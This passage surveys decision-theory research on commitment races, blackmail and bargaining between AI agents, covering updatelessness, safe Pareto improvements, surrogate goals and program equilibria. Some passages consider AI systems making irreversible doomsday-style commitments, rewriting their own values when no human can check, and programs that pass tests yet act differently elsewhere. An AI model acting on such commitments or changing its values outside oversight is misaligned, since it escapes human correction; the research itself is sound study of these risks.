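A more promising difference is how a blackmailer became unconditional. Some may always have been fanatics, and others may have made themselves fanatics because they expected targets to yield to fanatics. A target who pays the first kind and refuses the second removes the reason to convert. But she has to be able to tell them apart, and a convert will try to look like a lifelong fanatic. If she can't, she has to decide whether to refuse them all and lose 100 each time.

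According to a 2025 argument, agents need not hurry to commit. An agent has no deadline until she looks at what the others have committed to, so she can think as long as she likes, settle on a demand close to half, and only then look. If everyone does this, their demands should nearly match, and milder punishments can keep a small overlap from causing a disaster. But while she thinks, she must avoid picturing her opponents too accurately, which may be difficult if she is trying to work out what they will consider fair.

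The person who proposed this soon found a more serious gap. Suppose she adds an exception to her policy, and yields to anyone who bound himself before he could have known that she would add it. The exception seems well worth including, because it spares her some ruinous fights and can't tempt anybody into making a threat, since the people it covers didn't know about it. But she would then yield to a blackmailer who rushed into his commitment without thinking about her, and not to those who took the time to think about her first.

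## Commitments that can be revised or made less destructive

An agent who hurries to commit may later think of something that would have changed her mind, and two agents who both hurry may end up committed to fighting each other. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit the damage. An agent can make a commitment that she can revise if she discovers she had overlooked something. Both sides can also keep their demands but agree on a less destructive outcome if those demands clash.

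### Discovering a possibility too late

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider what an updateless agent should do if the starting beliefs that guide her left out something she had never thought of, as opposed to something she was unsure about. She is like someone who learns of a rule halfway through a board game.

In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a man who predicts her perfectly and moves first, so she sees his move before she chooses. She loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves when he drives on, and nothing if he swerves and she drives on. Alice assumes that he will do whatever is best for him given her policy, so she plans to drive on no matter what, expecting him to foresee this and swerve.

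Then he drives on. Only now does it occur to her that some predictors might drive on whatever she planned to do.

A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and crashes. This is consistent, but a bad way to handle an important oversight. Ignoring the discovery may also be impossible, for instance if she has discovered a rule against the move she had planned.

An open-minded agent asks what probability *p* she should have given to such predictors at the start, had she thought of them. She then follows the policy that would have been best from there. If she drives on regardless, she loses 10*p* on average. If her policy is to swerve whenever the other driver drives on, both kinds of predictor will drive on, so she always loses 1. She therefore swerves if *p* is above 1/10.

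This differs from ordinary updating. A normal predictor would have swerved if he had foreseen that Alice would drive on, so if she means to drive on, she can be sure that she has met the other kind. If *p* is only 1/20, she still drives on and loses 10, because that policy loses an average of 0.5 instead of 1 over all the predictors she might have met.

The threshold is the same as for a blackmail target who can't tell unconditional blackmailers from the rest, because the ratio of losses is the same in both cases.

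### How a normal predictor can exploit her

Suppose Alice would treat the two kinds of predictor as equally likely once she had thought of both. A normal predictor can foresee that she will think of the other kind only if he drives on, and that she will then swerve. So he drives on and she loses 1, whereas he would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

She could protect herself by returning to her original policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit her. In this game, she would then always drive on. But by her revised beliefs, half of all predictors drive on regardless, so this policy loses 5 on average instead of 1. No policy in this game is both the best by her revised beliefs and safe from exploitation. Macé and his co-authors would choose the best policy and accept that someone will sometimes exploit it.

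That seems the right choice if Alice trusts her revised beliefs, but a lot depends on where she gets *p*. If she treats the two kinds as equally likely, she gets 1/2 only because she has thought of two kinds. Macé and colleagues suggest that she might do better to consider what could have produced such predictors, for example an evolutionary process that favoured drivers who never swerve. A popular rule for revising beliefs after discovering a new possibility keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones, but it doesn't determine how probable the new one is. A blackmailer also has reason to frighten his target. He could enclose a newspaper cutting about fanatics who always publish. If she had never thought of them, keeping an open mind might lead her to pay, though the cutting wouldn't help him if she put the share of fanatics below one in ten.

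An open-minded agent might also want to become closed-minded, because others may find a fixed policy easier to predict, which makes it a more effective commitment. She would then have the usual reason to fix her policy early, before she had thought of everything.

### Updateless agents who never learn

In 2024, Demski defended open-minded updatelessness on different grounds, arguing that a strictly updateless agent has trouble learning. Suppose the stranger who asks for $100 after his coin lands tails comes back every week to ask for another $100 over the same toss. If the policy of paying was worthwhile the first time, it still is, so an updateless agent keeps paying for as long as it can afford to.

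In another, odder example from Demski, an agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she will live in a world run by lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse offers like the stranger's. She turns out to live on Earth and has overwhelming evidence of it, but she still refuses the stranger because her policy earns the reward in the lizard world.

An agent needs broad starting beliefs to learn much, and broad beliefs will include many strange possibilities like the lizards. Demski argues that we should be able to revise our starting beliefs because we are still finding out which ones we would endorse. One reader objected that strange possibilities can mislead ordinary decision-makers too. For example, someone might avoid apples all her life because she thinks a god will reward her for it after death. Demski replied that evidence can make this person doubt the god,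 whereas evidence about the lizards doesn't change an updateless agent's policy.

A second reader doubted that anyone could tell safe revisions from dangerous ones in advance, since somebody might punish any revision. Demski answered that an agent can compromise, for example by paying the stranger a limited number of times. This keeps some, but not all, of the benefit of being updateless. However, this approach doesn't specify when a blackmail target should stop refusing.

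*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) later proposed a definite rule that treats an agent's rival hypotheses as parties to a bargain. In its example, a machine doesn't yet know whether humans value puppies or rainbows. Either value would also apply to what happens in the world where humans want the other thing. Rainbows are slightly easier to produce, so always making rainbows scores 100 on average, while making whatever humans turn out to want scores 95. An updateless machine would therefore fill the universe with rainbows even after learning that humans wanted puppies.

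Under Demski's rule, the machine works out how well an ordinary updating agent would do if each hypothesis were true. It then picks the policy that maximises the product of the gains over those levels, so it can't give up all the gain under one hypothesis to increase the gain under another. The rule fails if exactly opposite things are valuable under two hypotheses, because no policy can then improve on both levels and the product of the gains can't rise above zero.

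### A waiting period for commitments

Alice revises her plan alone, but a protocol called Boomerang would give both drivers a chance to reconsider. The name refers to the game of Chicken, in which a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. In this version, the wheel comes back.

The drivers publish their commitments on a shared system that records the time, such as a blockchain or an international registry. Each commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, say a minute. Before the minute is up, the driver submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw her commitment. She can't pressure her opponent by showing him the decision early, because anyone who learns of it before the deadline can cancel her commitment. Only the driver who committed second may make his decision depend on the other driver's.

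Suppose each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice commits to driving on, and a second later Bob does the same before seeing her commitment. Ordinarily they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can seal a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. Alice keeps hers, so Bob swerves and loses 20, while she gains 10.

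They can do better under a further rule. Bob may offer to stop his car, call Alice the braver driver and pay her 1, provided that she withdraws too. She can make her withdrawal depend on his keeping the offer. She then gets 11 and he loses only 1.

The protocol still rewards whoever commits first, but a tie no longer has to be disastrous. Bob could still refuse to withdraw because he hopes Alice will back down or wants a reputation for ruthlessness. He could also bind himself outside the system, so commitments made within it need to be more credible than those made elsewhere. The protocol also uses time stamps to decide who committed first. If Bob commits in response to a prediction of what Alice will publish, the time stamps don't show which of them adjusted to the other.

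### Safe Pareto improvements

Suppose two countries are about to fight over a piece of territory. They could instead hold a lottery for it, with each country's chance of winning the lottery equal to its chance of winning the war. Neither has to lower its demands, and both avoid the fighting.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses this example to introduce safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). An SPI is a change to how a game is played that leaves no player worse off, and some better off, however the original game would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed the idea in 2022 for players who send representatives to play on their behalf. The players can jointly tell their representatives to play a modified game with different available actions and goals.

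An ordinary settlement is harder to reach because each side weighs the terms against how it expects the fight to go. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show the problem in a game they call Chicken with Concede (*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, 2026).

| Player 1's payoff, player 2's payoff | Player 2 drives on | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
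| Player 1 drives on | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 never has a reason to concede, since she does better by swerving whatever player 1 does. Without an agreement, the two are therefore playing ordinary Chicken. If each expects the other to swerve, each expects 5, but no settlement can give them 5 each because their combined payoff is never more than 8. Each also has a reason to claim to expect 5, whether or not they do.

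Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is a *token game*. Each player secretly writes "drive on" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The players have already bound themselves to a real action and a payment for every combination of words, which have no effect of their own.

| Player 1's payoff, player 2's payoff | Player 2 writes "drive on" | Player 2 writes "swerve" |
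|---|---|---|
| Player 1 writes "drive on" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff *v* from the original game has become 0.5*v* + 2.5. For example, if only player 1 writes "drive on", player 2 concedes, which gives them 8 and 0, and player 1 then pays her 3. If both write "swerve", she concedes and he pays her 4. If only she writes "drive on", she still concedes, but he pays her 5.

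If both write "drive on", they draw lots, with a 5/12 probability that they crash and a 7/12 probability that they both swerve. Each gets −2 on average. They keep some risk of a real crash because the dangers of the choices on paper have to be proportional to those of the choices in the cars.

A player who was sure of winning still gets 5, so she loses nothing by agreeing. The loser gets 3 instead of 1. The players therefore don't have to agree on who would have won, or even tell each other what they think.

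### Playing similar games alike

The token game is safe only if the players write "drive on" exactly when they would have driven on. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players ignore any act that is worse for them than some other act, whatever the others do, and that they play games of the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure here if each player's payoffs in one equal that player's payoffs in the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

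The argument for this is that such a change doesn't alter which of two gambles a player prefers, so it doesn't alter her best replies. Both versions of Chicken have an equilibrium in which each player drives on, or writes "drive on", one time in six. The average payoff in that equilibrium rises from about 2.67 to 3.83.

Real players might still be bolder when they lose 2 instead of 9 in a clash, even though the other payoffs have also moved closer together. In this game, if each would have driven on one time in six, each would have to write "drive on" about 47% of the time before the token game left them worse off on average. The margin could be much smaller in other games.

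To see how often such agreements are possible, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with three to nine acts per player and payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1. Agreeing on a single outcome gave an SPI in 7.5% of the games, and Oesterheld and Conitzer's method gave one in 6.4%. Plain token games, which involve no payments, gave one in 9%. Letting players promise to destroy some of their own payoff raised this to 10.6%, and letting them pay each other raised it to 46%.

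The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because in 71% of the games where token games with payments gave an SPI, only one player could gain from it. In one of the paper's examples, a game of Chicken, winning is worth 6 to player 1 and 5 to player 2. The best SPI reduces player 1's loss in a crash from 9 to 6 and does nothing for player 2. She might ask for a fee, but any fixed fee would leave player 1 with less than 6 when he won, so the agreement would no longer be safe for him. Games with random payoffs are also weak evidence of how often SPIs exist in real disputes, and the results with payments assume that players can transfer any amount without loss.

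Outsiders can sometimes help where payments between the players can't. Without Concede, the payoffs in the game above add up to 6, or to −18 if the players crash. The players can sell an investor a security that pays 24 if both write "drive on". If both do, they actually swerve and pay the investor 12 each, which leaves them with −9 each, as if they had crashed. The 24 goes to the investor instead of being destroyed, and the players have already shared the price he paid for the security. If he expects each player to write "drive on" one time in six, the security is worth 2/3 to him. Schelling's house buyer used a bet with a third party to make the seller give in, but this bet gives neither player an advantage over the other, as long as the investor can't influence the game and the players don't commit themselves to anything else before the sale.

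### Giving the blackmailer something harmless to threaten

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives surrogate goals as a main example of a safe Pareto improvement in its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026). An agent with a surrogate goal has come to care about something that didn't matter to it before, so that others will threaten that instead of what it already cared about.

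Suppose the woman with the ruinous photographs arranges to respond to threats to publish a picture of an empty chair exactly as she would to threats to publish the real photographs. The blackmailer loses 1 if he publishes the real photographs and 0.9 if he publishes the picture of the chair, because he runs slightly less risk. If she is equally likely to pay either way, he would rather threaten her with the picture of the chair. When she pays, she loses 10 as before. When she refuses, he publishes a picture that does her no harm.

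This changes only the damage done when a threat fails. The blackmailer still makes as many threats and collects as much as before.

She must also be as willing to pay to protect the chair as to protect her reputation, but once the letter arrives, she has no reason to pay to keep a chair out of the newspapers. If the blackmailer suspects that she would not pay, he goes back to threatening her with the real photographs. Like the target who resolves to refuse, she has to keep her resolve after the threat arrives, but hers is a resolve to give in. A person can hardly make herself care about a chair, but the Center on Long-Term Risk has in mind an AI system that designs its own successor and so can decide what the successor will care about.

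### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé ask whether players would adopt SPIs when each decides independently, based on their own beliefs about the other. They study program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting.

In one example, two people each submit a program to act as their AI assistant and arrange a meeting between them. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, and the second slot is worth the reverse. The third slot is worth 1 to each, and if the programs fail to agree, nobody gets anything. Each person thinks the other's program will probably ask for its owner's favourite slot but give way to a program that always insists on its own owner's favourite. So both submit programs that always insist, and no meeting is arranged. The programs can read each other, but by then their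 owners can't change them.

A renegotiation program uses an ordinary program as its default and adds a second stage and a rule that proposes improvements on bad outcomes.

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It compares the improvement that its own rule proposes on that outcome with the one that the other program's rule proposes.
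4. If the proposals match, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

The two people might both propose the third slot whenever their defaults conflict. Each then gets 1 instead of 0, and each program still proposes only its owner's favourite slot at the first stage.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no player expects to lose by adding this second stage. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes something different, the defaults determine the result. If the proposals match, both players do at least as well as they would have under the defaults. They also assume that a player who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate.

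The proof assumes that neither side punishes the other for being willing to renegotiate. Unless the two programs actually reach an improvement, each player must expect the other's program to treat hers exactly as it would have treated her default program. Otherwise, a player could look for opponents whose programs can renegotiate and demand more from them, because a clash with them would do less damage.

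### The payoff floor

Renegotiation fails if the two rules propose different improvements. To avoid this, each program can name a *set* of acceptable outcomes, and the players get an efficient outcome from the overlap. A program may name a different set for each opponent. Otherwise, a player who added a less favorable outcome to overlap with one opponent's set might end up with that outcome against another opponent who would have accepted something better for her.

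These programs let each player secure at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. That payoff is 1 for each person in the meeting example and −1 for each driver in the first version of Chicken, where the payoff was −5 for a crash and −1 for swerving alone. So even if both drivers had committed to driving on, each would do at least as well as if they alone had swerved.

A player can safely offer this much because her opponent gets no more from it than he would get by giving in to her completely, so he has no reason to hold out for the fallback. If she offered him more, he might drop her favourite outcome from his own set. This part of the proof assumes that her opponent won't respond to the offer by withdrawing anything he would otherwise have accepted.

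The paper also shows that neither player is guaranteed more than this floor, even if their programs renegotiate for many rounds and both sides gain in every round. Each player may expect the other to concede almost everything in the last round, so each concedes only a little at a time. If both do this, they finish barely above the floor.

The result is less comforting in the blackmail game. The efficient outcomes are (−10, 20), where the target pays, and (0, 0), where the blackmailer leaves her alone, so the floor is −10 for her and 0 for him. If a blackmailer who threatens everyone meets a target who refuses everyone, she would lose at most 10 instead of 100, and he would lose nothing instead of 1.

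But the risk of losing 1 had deterred him. Without a fallback, he leaves her alone if *q*, the chance that she refuses, is above 95%. If he loses nothing when she refuses, the threat is worth at least 20(1 − *q*) to him, which is positive unless he is certain she will refuse. A fallback that protects her when a threat fails can therefore encourage him to threaten her. The assumption about punishment rules this out, but a blackmailer has good reason to violate it.

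The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges a closely related flaw in the published program. The program offers its fallback to anyone who uses the same kind of program, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder against it. The Center thinks the remedy is to withhold the fallback from opponents who bargain harder because of it, though it hasn't yet confirmed this formally. But an opponent might demand more from anyone who uses SPIs, without checking for this condition, because he fears that studying people in more detail would let them influence him.

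### What both sides have to be able to do

Token games need a joint agreement that binds both players to acts and payments. Schelling's kidnapper and prisoner both wanted a binding promise of silence but couldn't find a way to make one, so they could hardly have set up a token game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld earlier studied, in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), promises that outsiders can check by watching the game, such as a promise to give up a weapon. These promises are easier to enforce, but they still require someone to enforce them.

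Renegotiation programs don't need a joint agreement, since each player submits a program alone, but they do require a great deal of transparency. Each player must be able to verify what the other's program *would* have done against a different opponent. Otherwise she can't tell whether he has raised his demands because she offered a fallback. People can't inspect each other's decision-making this way, and it is unclear to what extent AI systems will be able to.

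The players may also disagree about which SPI to adopt. In the random games, token games with payments produced a real conflict over this in about 8% of all cases, compared with 3% for plain token games and 0.2% for Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method. Payments make more SPIs possible, but also give the players more to disagree about. The payoff floor solves part of this problem because the players can reach it without agreeing on a particular improvement, but they still have to bargain over anything above it.

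### Early commitments that rule out SPIs

An SPI can't help an agent that has already bound itself never to use one. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that early AI systems, or the people directing them, may make crude commitments that leave no room for a fallback. Suppose one system demands half the say over a successor's values, and another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. If both keep these commitments, the device goes off. If both had added a clause replacing the device with an ordinary struggle for control, they could have kept the same demands and avoided the worst outcome.

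Well-meant rules could have the same effect. Suppose a developer forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed the people who could approve a change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone. That might solve this problem, but it would also let a system rewrite its values when nobody could check what it was doing.

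Even a system that keeps the option open may put others off, because an agent that expects failed bargaining to do less damage may demand more in the first place, much as an insured driver may take more risks. Others will therefore want some assurance before they take part. One standard is that an agent should demand the same amount whether or not the other side takes part. A stricter one is that it should demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the other side would not. An agent that asks everyone for 60% meets the first standard, but it fails the second if it would have asked for only 50% without the prospect of an SPI. Researchers disagree about whether the second standard is necessary.

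There is little evidence about present AI systems. The agenda reports an informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on its first tests of whether models are willing to make commitments. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, sets out how to continue this work and what should count as a clear mistake. One candidate from the agenda is recommending an irreversible commitment without looking for alternatives, despite having the time and tools to do so.

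The Center also sees a risk in adopting a surrogate goal too late, because surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal loses something it values if someone carries out a threat against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. An agent that sets its demands first and adds the surrogate goal afterwards has no such reason, because it knows that any threats will target something it doesn't yet care about. Others may then refuse to target the surrogate goal and instead threaten what the agent originally cared about.

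## Whether one commitment can come before another in logic

A target's refusal can keep a blackmailer from writing to her only if the refusal is logically prior to his threat. This requires that he predict her decision and that she not base it on a prediction of his. In the mechanical blackmail example, he predicts her decision by stipulation. Outside such examples, being the target doesn't guarantee either condition.

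### Blackmail between two programs

Suppose the threatener and his target each leave the decision to a short computer program. His program returns "threaten" or "don't threaten". Hers returns "pay" or "refuse", which is what she would do if he threatened her. Each program can read and run the other. A fixed program always returns the same answer. A predicting program runs the other player's program first. If his is a predicting program, it returns "threaten" only if hers returns "pay". If hers is, it returns "pay" only if his returns "threaten".

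| Target's payoff, blackmailer's payoff | Target's program always refuses | Target's program predicts his |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer's program always threatens | −100, −1 | −10, 20 |
| Blackmailer's program predicts hers | 0, 0 | No result |

If a blackmailer predicts his target's response before deciding whether to threaten her, and her program always refuses, his program can't finish until it has computed her refusal, while her program doesn't depend on his. Her refusal is therefore logically prior, and he leaves her alone. If instead the target does the predicting and the blackmailer's program always threatens, the threat is logically prior and she pays. If both programs are fixed, neither depends on the other, so neither commitment is prior, and he makes the threat and she refuses.

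If each program predicts the other by running it, his runs hers, which runs his again, without end. The mayor's problem seemed to avoid this only because the mayor could tell which kind of blackmailer she faced without predicting him.

Which program comes first depends only on which one runs the other. "Always threaten" and "always refuse" are the same kind of program, a single line that returns a fixed word, so either can come first. Some people conclude that logic alone can't favour refusing over threatening, since any proof that refusals come first would also work for threats if we swapped the words. That seems right about the order, but the two players' positions still aren't equal, because a collision hurts her much more than it hurts him.

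A human blackmailer can't run his target as a program, so he has to rely on what he can observe of her. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that partial views of this kind create no new equilibrium outcomes if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, at least when nobody randomises. In one of their examples, a player knows an opponent only from tests, and the opponent can pass every test and still act differently elsewhere.

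Suppose a blackmailer has heard that a woman once refused a demand for $10. She might have refused it even if she would pay a larger sum to save her reputation. If he relies on this story, his decision depends on how she treats small demands, so her resolve about large ones isn't logically prior to his decision.

### Matching texts and stopping at random

Researchers have studied how programs can avoid the endless loop, mostly in the prisoner's dilemma. AXRP's episode *49* (2026), a podcast interview with the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, describes a version in which each of two players can either take $1 (defect) or give the other player $3 (cooperate). Whatever the other does, each player gets $1 more by defecting, so both defect and get $1, although both would get $3 by cooperating.

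Oesterheld says that the idea of letting programs play such games dates from about 1984, and that others reinvented it perhaps three times. The early papers, including McAfee's in 1984 and Tennenholtz's in 2004, all found the same program. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. It never runs the other program, so there is no loop. If both players submit it, each gets $3, and a player who switches to anything else gets at most $1. A pair of programs like this, where neither player could gain by submitting a different one, is called a *program equilibrium*.

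However, an extra space in one program is enough to make both defect. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the words and defected anyway. Text matching also requires the players to agree beforehand on what to write. Before a blackmailer and his target could agree on a pair of programs, they would have to settle whether the target's program should pay.

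Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs play each other, each run starts another inside it until one cooperates outright, which takes 20 runs on average if the probability is 5%. Each program in the chain then copies the one inside it, so both players cooperate. The paper compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

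It works well in the prisoner's dilemma because both programs return the same act when they stop, but in blackmail they may return different acts. Suppose both players use the predicting programs from the table, but each program has a 5% chance of stopping at once, in which case his returns "threaten" and hers returns "refuse". If a chain of runs ends with his program, he threatens and she pays. If it ends with hers, he doesn't threaten, and she would refuse if he did.

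Each player's program works through its own chain with its own random numbers and is slightly more likely to end on its owner's preferred act. He therefore threatens about 51% of the time, and she independently refuses about 51% of the time, so he threatens and she refuses about a quarter of the time. She loses 29 on average, much more than if she always paid.

She can reduce her average loss by having her program predict less often. If it stops half the time while his still stops 5% of the time, he threatens in only about 10% of cases and her average loss falls to 9. If hers always stops at once, it always refuses, and her average loss is 5, because he still threatens in the 5% of cases where his program stops at once. But he can also raise his program's chance of stopping, and if both programs always stop at once, he threatens and she refuses every time.

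### Searching for proofs

A program can also look for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed this approach, and later work added a limit on proof length. A program called DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof within that limit that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate too.

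When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if the limit on proof length is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If there were a short enough proof of it, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove that both cooperate, and the programs find that proof.

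Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) argue in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that the outcomes of even single games like this are counterintuitive and poorly understood. One of the ten open problems they list is what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

Duclaux and colleagues solved it for a specific proof system and checked the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must act in opposite ways. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it would then be exploited, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. Neither finds the proof it searches for, and each takes its default action.

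Payoffs don't appear in these programs, so we can apply the results to blackmail by renaming the acts. In the table, both players search up to the same, sufficiently large limit.

| Target's payoff, blackmailer's payoff | She refuses unless she can prove he will threaten | She pays unless she can prove he won't threaten |
|---|---|---|
| He holds back unless he can prove she will pay | −10, 20 | 0, 0 |
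| He threatens unless he can prove she will refuse | −100, −1 | 0, 0 |

Surprisingly, a target does better against either of these blackmailers if her default is to pay. If her default is to refuse, her encounter with the cautious blackmailer works like DupocBot's with its copy. Both sides find proofs, and as a result the blackmailer threatens and she pays. Against the bolder blackmailer, neither side finds a proof, so the blackmailer threatens and she refuses. But paying by default isn't safe in general, because she will then pay a blackmailer whose program always threatens.

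In all four cases, each program's decision depends on what it can prove about the other program, so neither decision logically comes before the other. The programs' defaults still determine a definite result in every case.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas running one is easy. Programs that search for proofs and programs that simulate can still cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

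### Why stable programs don't settle the terms

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for these games. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs that meet two conditions. The players must be able to produce those payoffs by some choice of acts, possibly random, and each player must get at least as much as they could secure if the others tried to minimize that player's payoff.

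In the blackmail game, the target can always limit her loss to 10 by paying, and the blackmailer can always get 0 by making no threat. The theorem therefore allows an equilibrium in which he never threatens her, and another in which he always does and she pays. It also allows everything in between, such as an equilibrium in which he threatens half the time and she pays whenever he does, which gives her an average of −5 and him an average of 10. This equilibrium holds because his program threatens every time if hers isn't the expected text, and hers refuses to pay every time if his isn't the expected text.

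Some of the permitted equilibria are wasteful. In one, he threatens her about one time in ten and she refuses 20 threats out of 21. On average she loses 10 and he gains nothing, but neither can do better by submitting a different program.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gets a similar result for two players with a more general model of conditional commitments, designed to avoid circularity. It describes the potential of such commitments as "essentially unlimited". If a blackmailer and his target can read each other's programs, they can stabilise an agreement that she always pays just as well as one that she never pays.

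How programs predict each other can narrow the range of equilibria. Cooper and colleagues show that programs which simulate each other can reach essentially the whole range if they all have access to the same random numbers, but can't reach all of it otherwise. These results don't single out one of the remaining equilibria, however. DiGiovanni and colleagues add that this literature mostly studies equilibria, and so leaves out players who each submit a program suited to a different one. For example, their two scheduling assistants could read each other perfectly and still failed to arrange a meeting.

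### Who acts first, and the stupid winner

Yudkowsky ran into the same loop in 2009 while developing timeless decision theory. The theory could handle cases like Newcomb's problem, in which the other party's decision depends directly on one's own, but not cases in which two agents each want their decision to depend on *how* the other's depends on theirs. He could resolve this loop only when both agents faced symmetric problems, as in the prisoner's dilemma, because each could then expect the other to reach the same conclusion. Blackmail lacks this symmetry because only the blackmailer has the photographs.

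Later that summer, Dai described a game that seemed to reward a cruder way of thinking. Two artificial agents follow timeless decision theory and can't rewrite themselves. A third player designs another agent to join them, and the first two read its code. Two of the three agents, picked at random, then play a prisoner's dilemma without knowing whom they face. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

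If the designer submits an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), it will certainly defect. Each timeless agent is equally likely to face this newcomer or the other timeless agent, which will make the same choice it does. A timeless agent therefore gets 2.5 on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Both timeless agents cooperate, so the newcomer gets 6, whereas a third timeless agent would have got 5.

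Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the timeless agents instead defected whenever the designer submitted a follower of CDT. A designer who knew this would have a reason not to submit one. But the designer might submit one anyway and expect the timeless agents to adjust. Yudkowsky considered this question of who acts first unsolved.

Dai suggested that which commitment comes first might depend on who can simulate whom. If a powerful agent can simulate a weak one, but the weak one can't simulate it, the weak agent's decision comes first and the powerful agent has to take it as given. In Chicken, the weak agent then drives on and the powerful one swerves. Dai called this the problem of "stupid winners". Yudkowsky objected that an agent can always leave some of its computing power unused, so a rational agent should never regret having more. Dai replied that a timeless agent can't always do this,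 because its opponents might decide to use less as well, or might distrust an agent they can't simulate.

In another of Dai's examples, extra computing power leaves everyone worse off. Two similar agents play a prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second has enough computing power to work out the first agent's move. Once it knows that move, its own choice gives it no more evidence about what the first agent did, so it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too.

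Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that timeless agents would have this problem. If every agent wants to be first, he argued, that is a reason to doubt that any fixed order decides the matter. Being first isn't always an advantage, since in rock-paper-scissors a player who can predict the other's move wins.

His most interesting argument is about a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it. The cardboard comes first in logic, because nothing the other player does or plans can change the word. But if the person who chose the word did so because she expected timeless agents to cooperate with a piece of cardboard, her choice depended on a prediction about them, and it is no longer clear that the cardboard comes first.

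Dai replied that a designer might make an agent crude so that nobody could tell it from one that had always been crude. Another participant answered that if many designers did this, people would start to suspect every crude agent of being a trick. A blackmailer who copies a fanatic would face the same growing suspicion, which helps future targets more than the current one.

In Demski's account of logical time, an agent that predicts something is trying to be later than the thing it predicts. Two agents that predict each other are therefore competing to be later, even in games like Chicken, where being earlier is an advantage. Standard equilibrium theory in effect puts each player after the other. Demski leaves open whether this is a mistake or whether logical time can loop.

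Demski also points out that an agent who predicts another without working through all of the other's reasoning must accept some risk of error. Priority is therefore a matter of degree. The man with the photographs goes ahead if he thinks the chance that his target will pay is greater than 1 in 21, so even a real and settled refusal may not stop him if he can predict it only roughly.

### If the program had returned something else

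The claim that the blackmailer's decision depends on the target's refusal means that he would have written to her if she had been going to pay. Someone choosing which program to submit can test this by substituting a different program and running the game again. The target's program can't run this test itself, because its text is fixed and it returns only one answer.

Soares and Fallenstein explain why the standard theories don't help. In evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by what would probably be true given that it takes the act. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain it won't take the act, these probabilities are undefined, because they condition on an event with probability zero. A little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best available act only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits. Taking that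 act would be evidence of damage, so the agent would expect to need an expensive reset and might reject the act.

CDT avoids this by holding fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the blackmailer's prediction. Soares and Fallenstein instead want to change the decision procedure's output wherever anyone computes it. Doing so requires the kind of diagram that functional decision theory assumes is available. Soares and Fallenstein considered no existing version of the idea fully satisfactory.

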